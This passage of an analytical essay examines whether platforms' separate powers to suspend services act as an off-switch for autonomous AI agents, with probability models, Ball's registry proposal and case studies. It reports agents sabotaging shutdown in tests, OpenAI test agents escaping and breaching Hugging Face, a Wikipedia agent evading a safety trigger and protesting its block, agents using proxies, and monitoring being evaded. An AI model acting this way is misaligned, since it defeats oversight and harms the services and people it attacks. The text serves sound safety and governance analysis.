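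An operator who can provoke lockouts by filing abuse reports would also get some of this influence. With enough well-timed suspensions, someone could in effect veto the agent's actions one at a time. That would be directing the agent, which operator independence is supposed to rule out.

The threat of suspension gives a platform only limited control over an agent. It can discourage a kind of post, but it cannot dictate exact wording or order a trade. Human fund managers also watch what they post, and this does not give X control of their funds. Qu and colleagues also expect developers to make agents less dependent on any single platform, since account suspensions and policy changes are already among the main risks that agents face.

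Secrecy is a more serious problem. Anyone can read the fund agent's code and check that the enclave is running it, but X does not disclose its reasons for suspending or returning an account. The flaw in Meta's recovery tool shows how long outsiders can be unaware of a fault. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that people on Telegram had discussed the flaw since March. Meta announced on 1 June that it had fixed it. In between, ordinary Instagram users could not inspect the tool and see that a basic check was missing.

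The objection therefore succeeds only in part. A single suspension leaves operator independence intact, however much depositors lose. Recovery makes the claim conditional, because the operator could speak as the agent if the platform gave the account back. Depositors can check the enclave themselves, but they must trust the platform not to return the account.

### What an honest claim would disclose

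Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, shows what a candid claim looks like. The paper describes a small agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain, where nobody can any longer change the programs that govern it. Such an agent might tempt its builder to call it unstoppable. Suzuki instead lists four conditions that have to hold for it to keep running:

- The blockchain keeps producing blocks.
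- The agent's account holds enough money.
- Somebody runs the computer that generates the proofs the agent needs for each step.
- A designated key signs the data that the agent receives.

Suzuki also discloses that the operator controls these conditions in this deployment, both running the computer and holding the signing key. The program requires the signing key to differ from the agent's own key, but Suzuki points out that one person may hold both, so separate keys don't prove that separate people are involved. Suzuki also distinguishes halting the agent from seizing it. The operator can halt it by withholding the next step, or seize it by copying its private key, which is stored on an ordinary computer.

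A similar disclosure for the fund agent would name every company the agent depends on. For each one, it would state whether the company can only stop the agent or can also speak as the agent, and whether the operator could get the company to do either. It would also state who opened the account and what evidence of ownership the operator still has, since a support desk would look at that evidence.

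It would also have to cover any way the program itself lets people regain access, such as TEE_HEE's release of its passwords after seven days. *Liquefaction* describes keys that a program controls but lets certain people use for certain purposes. The claim that only the program has the key can therefore be true even if the code lets the operator use the key regularly.

The company behind the fund might write something like this:

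> We cannot move the fund's money or change its program. We opened its X account and no longer have the password, but X could give the account back to us or to someone else. Only messages signed with the fund's key come from the fund. If our model provider cuts the fund off, the fund cannot trade, but you can still withdraw. If our cloud host shuts the fund down, nobody can withdraw until it restarts.

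This is a more modest statement than "fully autonomous", and depositors can verify only some of it. They can use attestation and the published code to check the parts about the program, the key and withdrawals, but they cannot check what X will do. The statement also needs a date, because X can change its terms and recovery procedures after the company publishes it.

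## The argument that separate platform powers form an off-switch

The companies named in the fund's disclosure statement weaken its claim to independence. They are also best placed to stop the fund if it starts to do harm, because its operator can no longer change the program or log in to its accounts. The value of their powers depends on how well they would work against a dangerous agent and how often they would be used against one that is not dangerous.

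### What makes an off-switch distributed

A distributed off-switch is a set of separately held powers to cut off services, which together can halt an agent even though no holder controls it. Nobody has to design one, because it exists wherever an agent depends on several companies that can each refuse to serve it. X, the model provider and the cloud host can each do this to the fund. Account recovery is not part of the off-switch, because it lets somebody act as the agent.

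Unlike a platform suspension, a developer's shutdown command relies on the developer's access to the agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the emergency brake that OpenAI built afterwards. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The fund's company gave up that kind of access when it sealed the program.

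Commands also need something to enforce them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling an agent to stop achieves little if it can still use its tools. Perez's law article on interrupting AI systems, *The Law of Stop* (2026), cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Perez cautions that such tests are artificial and that models often suspect they are being tested. Still, a company that closes an account doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that works on the same principle by blocking an agent's credentials, but someone at the organisation running the agent has to use it.

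Controls built into chips could stop an agent that no platform had noticed. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence. Perez observes that this reverses the default, since the computation ends unless somebody renews permission. But Axios reports that existing versions of the technology would need to be made harder to bypass, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

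A single state-held switch lets one authority stop everything at once. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Blockchain Commons, which promotes computing that no outside authority controls, concluded, "The off-switch exists, and now we know who controls it." *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that treats a central off-switch as a goal, leaves open who should control it and how to prevent hackers or a misaligned AI from using it to shut off other systems. If the powers stayed with separate companies, no one could stop everything with a single order or by taking over a single switch.

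### Six places to halt a running agent

Perez identifies six sites at which somebody can halt a running agent. A halt at any one of them is partial.

| Site | What a halt achieves | Where it falls short | Who usually controls the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no more output | The program may still carry out earlier instructions | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The program loses access to a tool | It may retry, use another tool or take another route | Deployer |
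| The program's server | The program stops | Somebody can start it again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, and its earlier requests to tools stand | Model provider |
| The computing hardware | The agent's model loses its processors | Export controls govern who can acquire chips, not what the chips run | Chip maker or regulator |
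| The power supply | The equipment goes dark | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

"Deployer" is Perez's term for whoever puts the agent to use, which here is the fund's operator. Sealing the agent changes the deployer's place in the table, because the operator can no longer choose which tools the program uses. It may still be able to end the server's rental, but otherwise it has to ask the cloud host. The companies on the other side of each interface keep their powers, so X can close the account and an exchange can refuse an order. People can therefore still halt a sealed agent, but outsiders control more of the places where it can be halted.

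These outside powers work because the model can act only through ordinary software. Perez notes that closing an account, revoking a credential or cutting a connection stops that software "whatever the model produces". This holds even for a very clever model, as long as it has no other way to act.

Stopping the agent at any site does not undo what it has already done elsewhere. Perez lists sent messages, orders, payments, calendar and database entries, and changed records as effects that remain. Suppose somebody hijacks the fund agent's reasoning and the agent sends $2 million of its $10 million to a thief at noon. If the cloud host shuts the server down five minutes later, it saves the other $8 million, but the $2 million is gone. Orders that the agent left with an exchange may still go through that afternoon, and the agent will not be running to cancel them.

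One remedy is to delay important actions. Perez suggests holding certain transfers so that an authorised person can step in before they become final. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also proposes cancellation periods for high-value commitments, though it concedes that these work only at human speed. The blockchain doesn't reverse payments, so the fund would need to build the delay into its own program. A rule that holds any transfer above $100,000 for a day would have given the cloud host time to save all the money, but it would also delay withdrawals by honest depositors.

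### The argument and its weak points

The case for valuing these powers has five premises:

1. Some agents will be beyond their operators' control.
2. They will still need services that other people provide.
3. Providers can notice serious harm and cut the agent off.
4. Many separate holders are harder to capture or disable than one.
5. Stopping a harmless agent by mistake costs less than being unable to stop a harmful one.

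Predictions that AI agents will escape their developers' control are common. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, describes an AI system that arranges to run on rented hardware that its developer can't unplug. The article also quotes sceptics about the Hugging Face break-in, including Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who argues that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, in a test environment with very lax security. On this view, the incident is evidence of negligence, not of AI breaking free. The models also never left OpenAI's own computers, so somebody could have switched them off.

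Misra's objection is a good reason not to read too much into that incident, but the premise doesn't depend on an agent escaping. TEE_HEE's builders deliberately locked themselves out of its accounts. Dean Ball (2026), in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, reports meeting people, some well funded, who intend to release swarms of agents that no human owns. Allen and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to blockchain technology, list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining it with AI.

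**Dependence on services.** Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a large AI model needs a lot of computation, and somebody has to pay for it. Qu and colleagues express this as a break-even condition:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

An agent pays most of these costs to companies that could refuse its business. Even an agent with plenty of money can therefore stop running if it depends on a single host or on an account that requires proof of identity.

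Qu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such centralised control of self-sovereign agents "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread its work across providers and countries. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that an AI system that has spread widely across personal computers would be much harder to shut down than one in a few data centres. Withholding services can help only while an agent still needs them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and recommends preparing for the impossible kind by limiting in advance what an AI could attack.

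Making autonomous agents less common is still worthwhile, and a platform's refusal to serve an agent can help by making it unprofitable, even if the refusal doesn't stop it directly. Suppose an agent earns $100 a day and spends $80. If its model provider drops it and the next cheapest provider charges $30 a day more, the agent loses $10 a day and eventually runs out of money. If many agents fail this way, there will be fewer of them.

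**Noticing harm.** According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. So a service can defend itself without access to the agent. It can sometimes also find out which account is behind an attack. *Who Owns This Agent* (2026) proposes that the victim place content where the agent will read it, within a narrow time window. The model provider can then search its logs for the session that received the content and identify the account. This requires an honest provider that keeps logs, and it doesn't work on an agent that runs its own model. A sealed agent's account may lead only to a cryptocurrency wallet, but the provider can still suspend the account.

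Quiet harm is much harder to catch because each company sees only part of what the agent does. If the fund lies to depositors on X while it trades normally, the exchange sees ordinary orders and the cloud host sees an encrypted machine. Even a developer with full access to its own model misses a lot. Axios reports that Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring in ten trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only eight in all ten trials.

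The evidence is more hopeful for agents that drift into wrongdoing. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Such a monitor needs the agent's steps in order. A model provider can often see them, because each request usually describes what has happened so far, but X and the cloud host can't. The premise is therefore fairly safe for break-ins, spam and anything else that makes victims complain, but doubtful for fraud carried out slowly.

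Several companies can each suspend an agent, so if one goes bankrupt, takes a bribe or doesn't care, the others can still act. A government that wanted to protect a harmful agent would have to pressure all of them. But the separation may also mean that nobody acts. Hu and Fangting write that responsibility for a sealed agent "smears across" model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can stop it. This is overstated for an agent like the fund, whose cloud host can stop it without help from the others. It is more accurate for an agent with several hosts, each of which can assume that someone else is responsible.

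Separation also makes abuse easier. Somebody who wants to silence the fund needs to capture only one of the three companies, as long as the fund can't do without that company's service. Perez adds that each extra party with the authority to stop an agent gives an impostor someone else to impersonate. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

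A captured company can withhold only its own service, so an agent with an alternative can keep running, which would not be possible with a single switch. This defence fails if the companies are less separate than they appear. Gulf News describes how a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks in 2024. Five platforms that rent servers from the same host, or buy fraud detection from the same vendor, may behave like a single holder of the switch.

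Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that terminating an agent may be costly or impractical when a lot depends on it. Companies also stop agents for reasons unrelated to safety. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that current laws and terms of service give platforms practically unlimited discretion to block agents. Boulos argues in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (2025) that arbitrary blocking threatens liberty because it restricts the people who rely on the agents.

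The usual answer is that a company can lift a suspension, whereas nobody can recall stolen cryptocurrency. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes pairing every mechanism for interrupting agents with a procedure for resuming them safely if the interruption was unwarranted. Such a procedure reduces the harm from a mistaken suspension but does not remove it, and whether that harm is smaller than the harm a suspension could prevent varies from case to case.

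The fund shows how. Suppose its model provider suspects that a hijacked agent is about to give away all $10 million. Stopping it saves $10 million if the suspicion is right. If the suspicion is wrong and the market falls that day, stopping it costs $1.5 million, as in the earlier example of a sale that the agent could not make. With p as the probability that the suspicion is right, stopping is the better choice when

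p × $10 million > (1 − p) × $1.5 million

which holds when p is above about 13 percent. On a calm day a mistake costs very little, and a much weaker suspicion would be enough. An agent that schedules operations in a hospital might need near certainty. The premise is thus reasonable for an agent that may be stealing or hacking, but not for every agent. There is also no guarantee that a company will do this sum on its users' behalf. The depositors bear the cost of a mistaken suspension, while the company may mainly want to avoid bad publicity.

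### Substitutes, coordination and mistakes

The protection that separate powers provide depends heavily on whether the agent can replace a service it loses. Suppose a harmful agent uses five services, and each provider independently has a 0.3 probability (an invented figure) of noticing the harm and acting on it.

If the agent needs all five services, it survives only if every provider fails to act. The chance that they stop it is

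1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.83, or 83 percent.

If it can live on any single service, all five providers have to act, and the chance is

0.3⁵ = 0.0024, or 0.24 percent.

Now suppose all five providers follow one shared blocklist, which has the same 0.3 probability of including the agent. Either all the providers act or none do, so the figure is 30 percent for both agents.

Providers can also cut off harmless agents by mistake. If an agent needs five services, and each provider independently has a 2 percent chance of wrongly cutting it off, the agent has a 9.6 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of losing at least one service and stopping.

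Most agents fall between these extremes. The table also includes an agent that needs its only social network, either of two cloud hosts and either of two model providers. For the shared list, the table uses the same 2 percent chance of a mistake.

| What the agent needs | Harmful agent stops, separate decisions | Harmful agent stops, shared list | Harmless agent stops, separate decisions | Harmless agent stops, shared list |
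|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five services | 83% | 30% | 9.6% | 2% |
| The network, one of two hosts and one of two model providers | 42% | 30% | 2.1% | 2% |
| Any one of the five | 0.24% | 30% | About 3 in a billion | 2% |

Substitutes matter more than the number of providers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that stopping one part of a distributed system stops the whole only if the other parts depend on it or somebody can stop them too. If the harmful agent has a second host and a second model provider, the chance of stopping it falls from 83 to 42 percent. The agent that can keep running on any one service would be stopped half the time only if each provider had an 87 percent chance of acting.

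An agent that expects to lose its accounts has good reason to arrange alternatives in advance, which weakens the argument for a distributed off-switch. A small honest fund may never do so. Separate platform powers are therefore most effective against unprepared agents, which are not the most dangerous ones.

Coordinating through a shared list raises the chance of stopping the best-prepared agent from 0.24 to 30 percent. But it lowers the chance of stopping the agent that needs all five providers from 83 to 30 percent, because the other four no longer make up for one that overlooks the harm. Providers could avoid that loss by using the list in addition to their own judgement, but they would then add the list's mistakes to their own.

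Coordinating is hard. Perez cites Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Containing it took antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers around the world, working together voluntarily. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, compares a universal switch for AI to shutting down the internet globally. He advises organisations to control their own agents and keep other people's out. That amounts to a distributed off-switch without coordination, which has the weakness shown in the bottom row of the table.

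When few agents are harmful, most of the agents that platforms stop can be harmless. Suppose 1,000 agents each need all five services and 10 of them are harmful. If each service decides separately, they stop about 8 of the harmful agents and about 95 of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten of the stopped agents have done nothing wrong. This happens because nearly all the agents are harmless and each one faces the 2 percent error rate five times. A quick way to appeal may therefore do more good than a slightly better detector.

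Real providers read the same news reports and copy one another's decisions, but they do not fully coordinate, so the true figures probably lie between those for separate decisions and those for a shared list.

### Ball's case for admitting lawful agents

Providers could avoid judging agents one by one if they shut out every agent that has no human behind it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strict identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work sites to keep rogue AI from spreading and gathering resources. A test of whether the customer is human would exclude honest agents too.

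Ball thinks that a full ban would make matters worse. He expects self-sovereign agents to arrive whatever governments do, and they will have to pay for their computation. They could earn money by freelancing, but he predicts that competition among agents will push pay down to subsistence level. Crime, such as breaking into companies' systems or blackmailing people with secrets found in public data, sometimes pays better. If every lawful business refuses to deal with such agents, crime is their main remaining source of income. Ball compares this to the War on Drugs, which in his view worsened the problems it was meant to solve.

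His alternative is to give each agent a unique, permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. If an agent worked for a person, its identifier would be traceable to that person, who could then be held responsible for it. A self-sovereign agent would have its own identifier, and services would admit it as long as it obeyed the law. If it committed crimes, the system would blacklist it from the legitimate economy and freeze its assets.

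A blacklist works only if the identifier is permanent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the same point about reputation records, because an agent without a persistent identity can escape a bad record by coming back under a new name. Since agents are easy to create, a blacklist of names would achieve little unless services also refused agents that have no identifier or were suspicious of new ones.

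Ball would still let people speak anonymously online, but would not let anyone rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. Ball also argues that self-sovereign agents should by default face tight restrictions on buying property and operating physical machinery, so that they can't, for example, buy all the houses on a street and demolish them.

Ball also considers attaching the identifier to a whole model family. Serious crimes by one agent could then get every self-sovereign agent that uses the same model blacklisted. This would give the AI systems that increasingly carry out AI research a reason to make their successors behave well. Ball offers this partly as a thought experiment, and says that the threshold would have to be much higher than one crime. The rule would also penalize agents that had done nothing wrong. The imagined fund could lose its host, its model and its account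 in one day because of what a stranger's agent did.

The claim that exclusion causes crime is a plausible prediction, but Ball says he is highly uncertain about how much crime agents would commit by default. His point about the cost of computation also counts against the claim, since many excluded agents might run out of money. A ban could then leave fewer agents overall, with a larger share of criminals among those that survive. Whether that is worse than admitting all of them depends on how many turn to crime and how much damage each one does, and nobody has data on either yet.

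Freezing an agent's assets would also have limited effect, because a bank or an exchange can freeze money that it holds for the agent but not a wallet whose key only the agent has. Companies could still refuse payments from a blacklisted wallet, which would leave the agent with its money but fewer places to spend it.

### How a registry concentrates the power again

A company that refuses everyone on a blacklist lets whoever keeps the list decide whom it refuses. Ball's registry would therefore behave like the shared blocklist in the table. Its main attraction is that it would be far better than separate companies at stopping a criminal agent with many alternatives. But a false entry would cut an honest agent off from every service at once, and having a second host would no longer help. Whoever controlled the registry, by law, bribery or hacking, could shut any agent out of the legitimate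 economy, which is the danger that separate holders were supposed to avoid.

Ball admits that it would be hard to find somebody to trust with this. He thinks a scheme led by the US government would probably fail, because of the government's general incompetence and the public's distrust of federal identity schemes. A start-up or nonprofit that doesn't exist yet might have to build it, with government as a partner. Perez, writing about off-switches in general, argues that a single authority over every site would need a working channel to each one, and would have to put the interventions in the right order and confirm that each had taken effect. Perez doesn't think dividing the authority among several agencies solves this, since they would have to coordinate as well.

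Dividing up what the registry knows would help protect owners' privacy. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a national system of agent identity in China that would split the knowledge linking an agent to the person responsible for it. The paper argues that owners have legitimate reasons not to be constantly visible to every platform. This split limits what any one official can learn about an owner, but it doesn't by itself limit who can blacklist an agent. It also does little for a self-sovereign agent, which has no owner to protect.

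A more promising change would be for the registry to identify agents and publish evidence about them, while each provider decides whom to serve. This fits the principles in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, which call for agents to disclose their purpose and who authorised them, and for platforms to disclose how they treat agents and restrict them only in proportion to concrete harms. Suppose that a published finding of fraud raises each provider's chance of acting from 30 to 80 percent. If the providers then decide separately, they have a more than 99.9 percent chance of stopping an agent that needs all five services, and a 33 percent chance of stopping one that can run on any one of them. Both chances are higher than with the shared list.

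The same figures apply when the finding is false. An honest agent that can run on any one of the five services would have a two-in-three chance of surviving, whereas a binding blacklist would certainly have stopped it. One that needs all five would almost certainly stop, even though nobody had ordered the companies to act.

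## How platforms have used these powers on AI agents

The probabilities in those calculations are invented, and there are few real cases from which to estimate them. Since 2025, X has suspended a maker of agent software, Wikipedia's editors have blocked an agent that wrote articles, large US banks have shut agents out of customer accounts, and Hugging Face has expelled several hundred agents that broke into its servers. In most of these cases, the agent lost access to the platform's service but kept running.

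### X and the maker of ElizaOS

Eliza Labs makes ElizaOS, software for building AI agents, including agents that post on X. In June 2025 X suspended the company's account and the personal account of its founder, Shaw Walters. Most public information about the reasons comes from the lawsuit that Eliza Labs and Walters then brought against X, so it mainly reflects their account of events.

CryptoSlate's *Eliza Labs files antitrust lawsuit against X, alleging AI agent monopolization* reports that Eliza Labs was already paying X more than $20,000 a year when X, after meetings in February, demanded that it buy a licence for $600,000 a year. According to Law Commentary, Eliza Labs declined and X suspended both accounts. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk's X over alleged anticompetitive actions* reports that the plaintiffs say X gave no warning and had no legitimate reason for the suspensions.

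X also sent a cease-and-desist order. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs files lawsuit against Elon Musk's X* reports that Eliza Labs claims to have complied, and that X still refused to reactivate the accounts. In talks that ran into August, X allegedly asked for technical documents as a condition of reinstatement and used them to build competing products at xAI, Musk's AI company. Part of this is hard to believe, because xAI released its companion character, Ani, in July, only weeks after the suspension, which left little time to build a product from Eliza Labs' documents. But X had been meeting with Eliza Labs since February and could have learned a good deal before June.

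No court tested any of this. MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* reports that a California judge moved the case to Texas. In December 2025, the Texas court dismissed the antitrust claims with prejudice, so Eliza Labs cannot bring them again. MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) describes the order as granting Eliza Labs' own motion. If so, the company dropped the claims, and the dismissal doesn't show who was right.

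The case is a poor test of the off-switch because the alleged trigger was a licence fee, not anything an agent had done. X also suspended the accounts of a company and a person, not those of the agents others had built with the software. The case is more useful as a warning about motives. A platform that sells its own agents has a commercial reason to suspend a competitor, and a suspended company may have no quick way to get its account back. Eliza Labs was still asking for its accounts back when it sued.

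### Wikipedia and TomWikiAssist

In early March 2026 an AI agent was creating and editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting under the account name TomWikiAssist. It ran on Anthropic's model Claude through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its own. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. Jacobs thought Wikipedia lacked articles on important subjects and that the agent could probably write decent ones. He told it to edit, but it chose the articles and made the changes without his approval.

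The volunteers who review every new Wikipedia article flagged the agent's writing on 6 March, and the agent admitted soon afterwards that it was an AI. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* dates the agent's first edits to the week it was flagged, but the agent later wrote that it had been editing for weeks.

One editor then posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent went quiet. Another editor blocked the account. Gizmodo reports that the reason was running a bot without approval. Wikipedia's general ban on articles written by language models came later, on 20 March.

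A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page. Within a week, the editor who had blocked the agent asked there what its purpose was, in case it was still active. The agent answered at length and named the person it said was its operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect, and the agent wrote a complaint accusing the editor of harassment. Wikipedia then removed the agent's access to the talk page too. The accused editor looked through the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two uses of the string.

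The block relied on Wikipedia's own software, which the operator could not change. The string worked only while the agent's program passed it to Claude unfiltered, so changing the program could defeat it. An operator locked out of a sealed agent could not have made that change. But a string like this would also be dangerous for the fund agent described earlier, because anyone who can send the agent a message can try it. A trader who wanted the fund to freeze while prices fell would only have to reply to one of its posts.

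After the block, the agent wrote about the incident on Moltbook and on a blog hosted by GitHub. In *The Interrogation* (2026), on Tom's Blog, it described the editor's string as an attempt to manipulate its responses. It accepted the block as fair. The blog's index lists more than a dozen later posts up to 17 March.

The agent's operator had a part in these posts, even though the agent appears to have simply moved elsewhere when a platform shut it out. In *Tom's Blog*, tom-assistant says that posts wait 24 to 48 hours and then "Bryan reviews before publishing", so Jacobs could have stopped them. Jacobs also said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about Wikipedia.

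Jacobs called the ban an overreaction, but the block did what the editors needed, since the account made no more edits. They were protecting an encyclopedia and the time of the volunteers who check it, rather than a product.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used residential proxies. These send traffic through home internet connections, so it appears to come from ordinary households. Editors blocked that account as well, and it stopped posting without protesting the block. The Wikipedian adds that neither agent was hard to catch. An agent that writes better and never admits what it is could avoid detection for much longer.

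### Banks and their customers' agents

In October 2026 several large US banks went further and blocked a whole class of agents. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which draws on reports by Axios and Reuters, some customers had given AI assistants their banking usernames and passwords, and the assistants logged in as the customers. The banks blocked the agents' logins and transactions, but the customers kept their accounts.

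The stated reason was that some agents had tried to do things their users had not asked for. Some had contacted the banks' call centres. There is little public evidence of harm, and neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money. Morgan Stanley, at least, blocked outside agents as a precaution. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* reports that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

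IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* gives a rare figure for how often platforms block agents. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said his firm was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, including attempts by Meta's assistant Muse.

An agent using a customer's password looks much like the customer to a bank. Mint reports that banks struggle to tell whether an agent is staying within its user's instructions. A bank that cannot tell obedient agents from disobedient ones can either admit all agents or refuse them all, and refusing them all blocks many that were following instructions. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity also raises the legal question of whether a service may exclude an agent that its own customer has authorised.

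Liability is an obvious motive. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, Bank of America was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would pay for a mistaken transfer. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points to a possible commercial motive. An agent can move a customer's idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest, and banks profit from cash that stays where it is. A bank would impose the same block whether it was worried about fraud or about losing deposits, so the block alone doesn't show which motive it had.

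Some firms are choosing to give agents only partial access. Citi lets customers share limited account information through approved providers but doesn't let agents log in or make transactions. Schwab is developing a connection through which an agent could read balances and do research but could not move money. An agent that manages somebody's budget would lose much less this way than through a suspension, and it could no longer move money, which is what worries the bank most. Partial access would not help an agent whose whole job is to trade.

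### Hugging Face and agents that nobody had claimed

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence that a platform can stop agents without help from whoever runs them. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test of their hacking skills and reached the internet. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly over six days.

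Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited this processing to run code on one of the servers. From there the agents collected credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise to 11–13 July. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrative control in several parts of the system.

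Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a pattern among those alerts exposed the intrusion. The company closed the routes the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. When it published its report on the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

OpenAI did not know what had happened either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and told Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident.

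The defence came too late to stop the agents from downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

Hugging Face also expelled the agents, but this did not halt them, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's tests continued, and on 19 July agents in those tests were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had carried out most of the attack.

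Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings before the breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity from the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI had the more complete off-switch because it could end the whole test, but it misjudged when to use it. Hugging Face acted on what it saw, although it knew much less and had a much weaker power.

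One of the stops in this incident affected the victim, Hugging Face. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which meant sending them large amounts of the attackers' commands. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours. The block did little harm because Hugging Face had this substitute, but a smaller company without the hardware to run such a model might have taken far longer to work through the more than 17,000 recorded events.

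In October 2026 Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, confirmed that it had found unauthorised activity by OpenAI agents on its sites. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Wikimedia's description of edits, heavy traffic and unsuccessful attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and dates the earliest edits on Wikipedia's test pages to 12 May. This activity took about five months to become public, longer than the Hugging Face incident, perhaps because it did far less damage.

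### Perez's count of stopped incidents

Individual cases reach the news because they are striking, so they don't show how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. To find out, Perez analysed the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400.

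Each model worked without access to the other's answers. It first classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. It then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez had fixed the questions in advance. He resolved the models' disagreements by rules he registered before applying them to the full set, and decided the hardest cases himself.

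Perez counted an action as a stop only if it interrupted the system while the harm was going on. In 2016, a security robot knocked over a small child in a shopping mall, and the mall withdrew its robots some days later. Perez did not count the withdrawal as a stop.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of all 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% |
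| An order from a government agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Platforms and cloud providers account for 14 percent of the 241 stops. They stopped slightly more systems than built-in technical switches did, but fewer than half as many as developers and other private organisations that made the decision themselves.

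Many of the incidents, such as the crash of a Tesla on Autopilot into a lorry, involved no platform that could have helped, so 2.8 percent is not a platform's chance of stopping a harmful agent. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved agentic systems. Most of these systems are unlike the fund agent, because Perez's definition includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, and 81 of the 120 incidents involved physical harm. Somebody stopped 32 percent of the agentic systems and 18 percent of the others. Perez doesn't know whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

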